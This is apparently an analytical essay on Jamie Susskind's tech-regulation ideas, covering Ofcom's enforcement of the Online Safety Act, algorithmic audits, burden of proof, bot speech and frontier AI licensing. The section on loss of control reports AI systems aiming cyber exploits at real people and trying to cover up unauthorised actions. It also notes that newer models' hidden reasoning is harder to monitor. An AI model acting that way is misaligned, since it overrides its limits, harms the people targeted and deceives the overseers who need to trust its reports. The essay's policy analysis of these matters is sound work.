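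Enforceable standards deal with harms that individuals cannot take to court. If social media gradually makes democracy worse, no single user has lost money they could sue for. Parliament could require a platform to have adequate systems for, say, removing misinformation about vaccines. The company would choose the methods, and the regulator would decide whether they were good enough. Susskind admitted that "adequate" is vague, but said that law has many vague tests that become clearer with use.

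He also wanted regulators to have more money, because companies can outspend them in court and outbid them for scientists. He proposed that governments employ people to anticipate problems, as "a fence at the top of the cliff" instead of an ambulance at the bottom.

Asked whether regulation would slow innovation, Susskind replied that a minimum standard can make companies compete to exceed it, and that people trust a restaurant with a hygiene certificate. He added that the GDPR made it easier for companies in different countries to share data because they follow the same rules. He accepted that bad regulation does harm, and that very dangerous technology might need "the brakes". His examples are reasonable, but they show only that regulation and innovation can coexist, not how many products a rule prevented or whether small firms can afford to comply as easily as Google can.

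### The Online Safety Act in practice

In April 2023 Susskind said he wanted something like the law the British government was then considering, under which platforms would need "adequate and proportional systems" to meet aims set by Parliament. The Online Safety Act became law six months later. According to Woodhouse's House of Commons Library briefing, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the Act requires services to have systems and processes that protect everyone from illegal content and children from harmful content. Woodhouse does not expect full implementation until mid-2027.

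The delay shows how much work a vague duty creates. Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, said in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026) that the regulator had taken on 450 people for online safety and spent a year and a half writing codes. He explained that until a code exists, there is nothing to measure a company against.

Ofcom has changed some companies' behaviour. It began enforcing age checks on pornography sites in January 2025 (Ofcom, *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content*, 2025). In September 2026 it fined one provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site brought in checks (Ofcom, 2026). Musk's platform, now called X, sends Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles users' complaints about hate and terror content. The first report showed faster reviews,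 but Ofcom still had concerns about how well X removes illegal material, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. This is close to what Susskind asked for in 2022, since Musk still runs the platform but has to answer to Ofcom.

Fines have been harder to collect. In *Online Safety Act*, an October 2026 letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, reported 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2 percent of that. Most of the early cases involved small overseas services, some of which had arranged their affairs to avoid enforcement. Ofcom can ask a court to disrupt or block a service that is still breaking the rules, but not one that has merely failed to pay. Griffiths expects larger firms to pay more readily because they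 usually have assets in Britain.

The effect on children is more worrying. At a hearing in November 2026, the chair of the Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *The Online Safety Act* (2026) cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child safety duties began. Nine months is a short time, and nobody knows what would have happened without the Act. Still, the main risk of judging systems is that a company can improve them on paper without changing what children see.

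Platforms have also restricted lawful material. Irandoost and Parry, in *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation*, describe examples that BBC Verify found after the duties took effect in July 2025. X restricted a video of a man searching rubble in Gaza for his family, although it showed no bodies, and footage of a speech in Parliament that was publicly available on Parliament's website. No official chose these items, so the Act was consistent with Susskind's rule that the state should stay out of individual decisions. But a company that fears a fine has a reason to restrict too much. The Act requires a complaints procedure for some of these mistakes, yet X removed the warning on the Gaza video after the BBC called, and most users don't have that kind of help.

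### Citizens' panels and the Irish vote

Susskind proposes deliberative mini-publics so that regulators and companies do not settle everything between them. In these, five to 500 citizens study a question for between a weekend and six months, with good information and rules that give everyone a chance to speak. He suggests, for example, that a panel look at the facts when one technology company wants to buy another. The panel would advise politicians rather than replace them.

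At Mishcon he went further and floated the idea of requiring people to attend a panel once a year. He was speaking off the cuff and must not have worked out how many panels this would take. Even with 500 people on each, Britain would need at least 100,000 a year.

Susskind's example of success is Ireland, where a Citizens' Assembly considered the constitutional ban on most abortions in 2016 and 2017. The assembly, made up of 99 ordinary members and a judge as chair, recommended letting Parliament legalize abortion. A parliamentary committee reviewed its recommendations, but voters made the final decision because the Irish constitution requires a referendum for any amendment. About 66 percent approved the change in May 2018.

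This is awkward for Susskind, who told Kelly he was "not wild about referendums" because people talk past each other and then count the votes. In Ireland the assembly worked out a proposal, and the referendum gave it an authority that 99 people could not. By contrast, Kelly had just described Bristol's referendum on abolishing its elected mayor, which had little public debate beforehand and a turnout under 29 percent. The two cases suggest that deliberation improves a referendum, which is a better argument for mini-publics than Susskind's contrast between mini-publics and referendums. But Irish voters might have supported the amendment without the assembly, so we can't tell how much it changed the result. And a panel on a company merger would not be followed by a national vote, so its authority would have to come from Parliament.

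### National rules and the talks between America and China

Susskind prefers national rules partly because he thinks global ones are unlikely, but also for a moral reason. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France but legal in the United States. He asks why French users should live under American ideas of free speech, or Americans under the decisions of a European court. He said companies already adapt to different countries. For example, a swastika posted on Twitter is hidden in Germany but may be visible in America.

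Susskind limits this argument to democracies. At Mishcon he criticised Apple for hosting an app in Saudi Arabia that lets men track their wives' movements. Without the limit, Apple could use his argument to defend the app as following local norms.

People usually worry that national rules will drive companies to wherever the law is weakest. Susskind answered that large markets set standards for everyone, as California did for car emissions and the EU did with the GDPR. He is probably right about the economics, but this reply weakens his moral argument. If companies everywhere follow a rule made in Brussels, people outside the EU live under a law they had no part in making, which he had just said nobody should have to do.

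National laws are spreading as he expected. In November 2026 Australia's Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee reported on a bill with a similar approach to Britain's, in *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026). Ofcom's unpaid fines show the weakness of relying on separate national laws. Griffiths notes that collecting a debt abroad can depend on whether a foreign court recognises a British judgment, so even a country that makes its own rules may need other countries' help to enforce them.

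Susskind told Mishcon that the Chinese and Americans agreeing on how to regulate a social media platform was "not going to happen in our lifetime", and he was equally doubtful about world rules for AI. Four years later, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

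Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards.

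Susskind's prediction has therefore held so far, since the two governments have a way to talk but no published common rules for AI companies or social media. His advice not to wait for a world agreement also looks sound. But he treated global governance mainly as a single set of rules for everything, and the autumn talks suggest that a narrower agreement may be possible. France and America can disagree about hate speech indefinitely without much harm to either. An accident with a military AI system, however, could hurt both sides whatever their values, so even rivals have a reason to agree on how to prevent one.

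## Talks and interviews on AI, 2018 to 2024: audits, proof and machine speech

In April 2023, Justin Kempf asked Susskind on Democracy Paradox why the law can't simply make companies hand over their code so that others can check whether it is legal. Susskind replied that many companies treat their code and data as trade secrets, partly because they understandably worry that rivals might copy them and users might game them. He said a court could override the secrecy, but the code might not help much, because the engineers who built a machine-learning system often can't explain why it reached a particular decision.

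### Systems that nobody can explain

Susskind said that engineers know in general how these systems work and how to train them. An individual decision is much harder to understand, because the system gives a subtle weight to each of countless variables, and the result can't be reduced to a few bullet points. He accepted that people are opaque too. The reasons a judge has to give for a judgment may not be the real ones, he said, "but at least there are reasons".

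This is truer of some software than of others. A bank can score loan applicants with a points system that has a dozen inputs, so that anyone it turns down can work out which input led to the refusal. Susskind didn't mention this option, but it fits his principle that if a company can't show that its system is lawful, "the problem is with the system, not with the law". The law could require a simple model where it does nearly as well as a complex one.

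For large language models, he has been right so far. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, which studies what happens inside the company's models, used to aim to fully understand their mechanisms by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Smith (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported a similar change at Google DeepMind.

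Partial explanations have improved, however. Researchers can translate some of a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses such tools to monitor its models, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. When a model misbehaves, the company tries to find out what it was "thinking" at the time. This comes close to explaining a single decision, which Susskind thought was very hard to do.

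His remark about judges has held up best. Many models now give reasons, in a sense, by writing out their reasoning before they answer, but as with a judge, the stated reasons may leave out whatever determined the answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

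### From looking inside to checking results

Susskind discussed algorithmic audits with the Carnegie Council in 2018. He compared the auditor to an accountant who checks a company's books, and imagined that systems that passed would get something like a Kitemark, the British mark of product quality. An audit can examine a system without making its trade secrets public, but it doesn't help much when the system is complex, because the auditor may understand no more of its workings than the engineers do.

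By 2023 he had an answer to that as well. The tester would ignore how a system worked and look at its results over a long period: how many people of each race apply for a job, how many succeed, and how this compares with test cases. A system with good results would get the Kitemark. Susskind credited the idea to others and called it regulation "at the system level".

Testing a system's results also catches bias that nobody intended. Susskind gave two examples. Face recognition trained only on white faces struggles to recognise other people. Older language models completed "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "nurse" because they had learned from text in which people wrote that way.

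In a hypothetical example, 1,000 men and 500 women apply for jobs at a large company, and its software invites 200 of the men (20 percent) and 60 of the women (12 percent) to an interview. If the software treated both sexes alike, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 times. A tester should refuse to give the software the Kitemark unless the men and women differed in some relevant way, such as experience. New York City has required comparisons of this kind for automated hiring tools since 2023.

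The test gives strong evidence against the system but very little about any one of the 440 women it rejected. At the men's rate, 100 women would have got an interview instead of 60, so 40 women missed out because of the gap. The other 400 would have been rejected anyway. Without knowing more about a rejected woman, the chance that she is one of the 40 is about 9 percent.

A good result can mislead too. Suppose another program invites 100 of the 500 women, matching the men's 20 percent, but rejects all 100 women who had taken a career break, while treating men with career breaks like any other men. A tester who compared only men with women would pass it. Susskind therefore went too far when he said that a certified system is "very unlikely, at the very least" to have discriminated against a particular applicant.

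With software, unlike with a human recruiter, someone can resubmit the woman's application with only her sex changed and see whether the answer changes. The test isn't perfect, because other details, such as the name of her school, may reveal her sex. But only the company can easily run it, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the company.

### Who has to prove what

Susskind told Democracy Paradox that a company should never be able to defend itself by pleading that its system is too opaque for anyone to know whether it discriminated. He said that once someone makes a credible allegation, the company should have to show that the system complied with the law, and he described this as a change people were proposing.

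British law already does much of this. Under section 136 of the Equality Act 2010, if the facts could lead a court to conclude, without any other explanation, that an employer discriminated, the court must find against the employer unless the employer proves otherwise. A company that could only say "we don't know why our software rejected her" would then lose.

But the applicant has to prove those first facts herself, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2021 in a case against Royal Mail. The woman in the example would need the figures of 20 and 12 percent, which the company has. A court may draw conclusions from an employer's silence, but it doesn't have to. Susskind's "credible allegation" sounds like a lower bar, though he didn't say how low, and this is where his proposal would change British law. If a rejection letter were enough, employers would have to defend every rejection. If the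 applicant needed statistics, she would be no better off than now. Making large employers publish their pass rates would get her past this stage without moving the burden of proof.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further, but for different harms. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

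This is close to what Susskind wanted. However, the directive compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination alone. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made proof easier in a wider range of cases, but withdrew it in 2025. The new rules will therefore give more help with proof to a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car than to an applicant rejected by a hiring program.

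### Friends' debts and Hotmail addresses

Some decisions seem unfair even when everyone can see how they work. Susskind told Democracy Paradox that Facebook had patented a way to judge people's creditworthiness from their Facebook friends' credit records. He also said that people with Hotmail addresses are "twice as likely to crash their cars apparently", and asked whether an insurer should be able to charge them more. The patent doesn't show that Facebook used the method, and he gave no source for the Hotmail figure, but his moral question doesn't depend on either point.

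He called existing discrimination law "utterly inadequate" here, because it protects characteristics such as age, race and sex, and having friends in debt isn't one of them. This is slightly too pessimistic. British law also forbids indirect discrimination, where a rule applies to everyone but disadvantages a protected group without good justification. People tend to make friends within their own ethnic group, so a lender that used friends' debts might well have to justify it. The Hotmail rule would be harder to challenge. It might disadvantage older people, but insurers can already use age if they have relevant evidence about risk. A careful borrower whose friends are broke has no claim unless the rule also disadvantages a protected group.

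Susskind didn't offer a rule for telling fair inferences from unfair ones. One difference between his examples is that drivers can easily switch from Hotmail to Gmail, while people can't make their friends repay a loan. That makes the Hotmail rule less unjust, but also useless once drivers know about it. The insurer therefore has a reason to keep the rule secret, which prevents anyone from contesting it.

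Susskind thought UK data protection law might help with this, because it lets people challenge important decisions that software makes alone and ask for a human review. But the reviewer may simply point to the same statistic.

### From slogan bots to AI "speech"

Susskind has worried about artificial voices since his first round of interviews. In 2018 he asked the Carnegie Council what place people would have in a democracy once it became hard to be heard over bots that work for pressure groups, parties or the rich. He admitted later that year, in his New York Times essay *Chatbots Are a Danger to Democracy*, that most political bots could do little more than repeat slogans. An award-winning chatbot called Mitsuku replied "I didn't even know there was a new one" when asked for its opinion of the New York Times.

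Even so, he thought bots were affecting politics. He cited an estimate that they had started 60 percent of the online talk about a caravan of Central American migrants before the 2018 midterm elections. He was right to hedge most of his figures, because outsiders can't easily tell whether an account is automated, and a count of posts doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The danger he had in mind is more realistic now, since modern chatbots can shift people's opinions in conversation.

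Susskind proposed that platforms use code to limit how many posts a bot could make in a day or how often it could reply to one person. Moderator bots would require other bots to give sources for suspect claims within seconds, and platforms would remove those that failed. He argued that people need not treat a chatbot's speech "with the same reverence" as human speech. The proposal is unexpected from someone who worries about coded rules that nobody can break. Bots have no claim to the leeway he wants for people, but if a platform mistook a person for a bot, the code would silence that person just as completely.

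The legal scholar Frank Pasquale took a similar line in *Preventing a Posthuman Law of Freedom of Expression* (2018), arguing that rules requiring bots to identify themselves are essential, and constitutional in the United States. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* is more cautious, because careless labelling laws could threaten anonymity and lead platforms to take down lawful posts by people. This is a serious problem for Susskind's limits, because a platform can't ration bots until it knows which accounts are bots, and the surest way to find out is to make everyone prove who they are. That would expose the whistleblowers whose anonymity he wants to protect.

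The Future of Free Speech's *Symposium on AI, Free Speech, and Human Rights* (2023) sets out the view that the First Amendment protects people's right to receive what AI generates, so restricting an AI system can violate its user's rights. This argument is fairly weak against the limits Susskind proposed in 2018, since few people ask a stranger's bot for repeated replies. It is a more serious objection to broader restrictions on AI speech, which could also cover chatbots that people choose to consult.

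At the same symposium, the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts, mostly doesn't cover what a company's own AI writes. Susskind thinks Section 230 protects platforms more than they need. If Volokh is right, American courts can already hold AI companies to a stricter standard, at least for libel.

In his UNESCO keynote in Dubrovnik in June 2024, Susskind argued that the challenges AI "speech" systems pose to the freedom of human speech would soon dominate platform governance, according to 11KBW (2024). His audience included media regulators who had come to exchange strategies, as Luxembourg's regulator, ALIA, recounts in *International Conference on the Governance of Digital Platforms*. It is unclear from 11KBW's one-sentence summary whether he feared that machines would drown people out or that companies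 would control what their chatbots tell people.

His prediction has not come true at the large AI summits. Before the 2026 summit in New Delhi, an analysis of the agenda found "human rights" and "accountability" largely absent from the main session titles, according to Tech Policy Press' *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression*. The work of platform regulators is a fairer test, and it gives his prediction some support. Ofcom has investigated Grok, the chatbot on X, though that case concerned sexualised images of real people, not the freedom of human speech.

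### Brakes and "AI overlords"

Susskind told the Carnegie Council in 2018 that *Future Politics* "isn't really about AI overlords taking over the world". He thought that might happen eventually, but that there would first be an important period in which particular people still controlled the technology. In 2022 he conceded to Bristol Ideas that brakes might "just sometimes" be necessary, but only for an "earth-destroying technology". When Kempf asked him in 2023 whether proper regulation meant putting the brakes on some current uses of AI, he answered, "I don't want to do that." He was excited about the benefits, and he blamed underfunded legislatures, politicians who don't understand the technology, and rules that industry groups have captured.

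This isn't quite a reversal, since Kempf was asking about existing applications, such as hiring programs, which won't destroy the earth. But Susskind didn't explain how to recognise a technology that might, or who would slow or stop it. In September 2023 he discussed AI and the future of humanity with Richard and Daniel Susskind on stage in London. The notice by 11KBW (2023) doesn't record what they said.

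People who want earlier action have a strong case against leaving loss of control for later. Susskind's remedies all apply to people: the owner who could lose a licence, the manager with professional duties, the company that has to prove its case. They only work if these people can control the system. If they can't, the penalty comes after the harm, which may be too large to put right. Testing by results has a similar weakness. A hiring program makes thousands of small decisions, so a tester can count its mistakes, but a catastrophic loss of control might happen only once, after many clean tests. The problem is more serious under Susskind's own theory, because nobody can hold power accountable if even its owners can't control it.

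Some of the evidence comes from an AI company. Lindsey acknowledges that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cited incidents from that summer in a joint letter to the US Senate. It called for mandatory safety standards and independent audits because, it said, companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The letter gives no details of the incidents, so Lindsey's admission is the better evidence.

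Some senators wanted to go further. Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and John Kennedy planned a bill for an AI "kill switch". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected neither proposal to advance.

These incidents undermine Susskind's assumption in 2018 that the loss of human control belonged to a later period than the one he was writing about, though they don't show that a catastrophe is close. His complaint about weak government also counts against a hasty pause, since officials who can't write a sensible licensing rule are unlikely to design a pause well. But that is a reason to build a capable regulator, which takes years, before a pause is needed.

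### Testing and licensing in 2026

Susskind was not unusual in wanting tests and licences for certain products in 2023. OpenAI was publicly calling for licences for powerful models at the time, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Opinion in Washington then changed, and American states mostly settled for requiring developers to publish their own plans for managing serious risks.

Susskind discussed regulation on two podcasts in 2024, but little of what he said is in print. Panopticon's *Regulation of AI (feat. Jamie Susskind)* (2024) dates the first to 15 March. He spoke about the pressing need for leaders to address AI's effects on society, and assessed the steps taken so far. HSF Kramer's *Public Law Podcast episode 16* came after Labour won the British election in July. The law firm's page for the episode includes the line "None of this means that AI is ungovernable", which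 sounds like him, but the page doesn't name the speaker.

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most powerful models. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares these laws. Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). By December 2026, licensing proposals were also back in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

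| Measure | Who tests the model | Condition for release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Independent auditors, yearly from 2028 | No government approval | Law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised bill |

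The Illinois law most resembles the audit that Susskind discussed in 2018, and the MONITOR Act is closest to the licensing he wanted in 2023. The SAFE AI Act goes beyond anything in his interviews because it would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too slow.

The White House has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Susskind's comparison with accountants is a useful warning, because auditors have a reason to be lenient with clients who choose and pay them.

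All these American measures deal with the most powerful models, while Susskind's examples were mostly about jobs, loans and insurance. None of the measures would require an audit of a small program that turned down every woman with a career break. The EU's AI Act comes closer, because it classes hiring and credit-scoring software as high-risk and requires it to pass checks before sale, but in most such cases the developer can do the checking itself.
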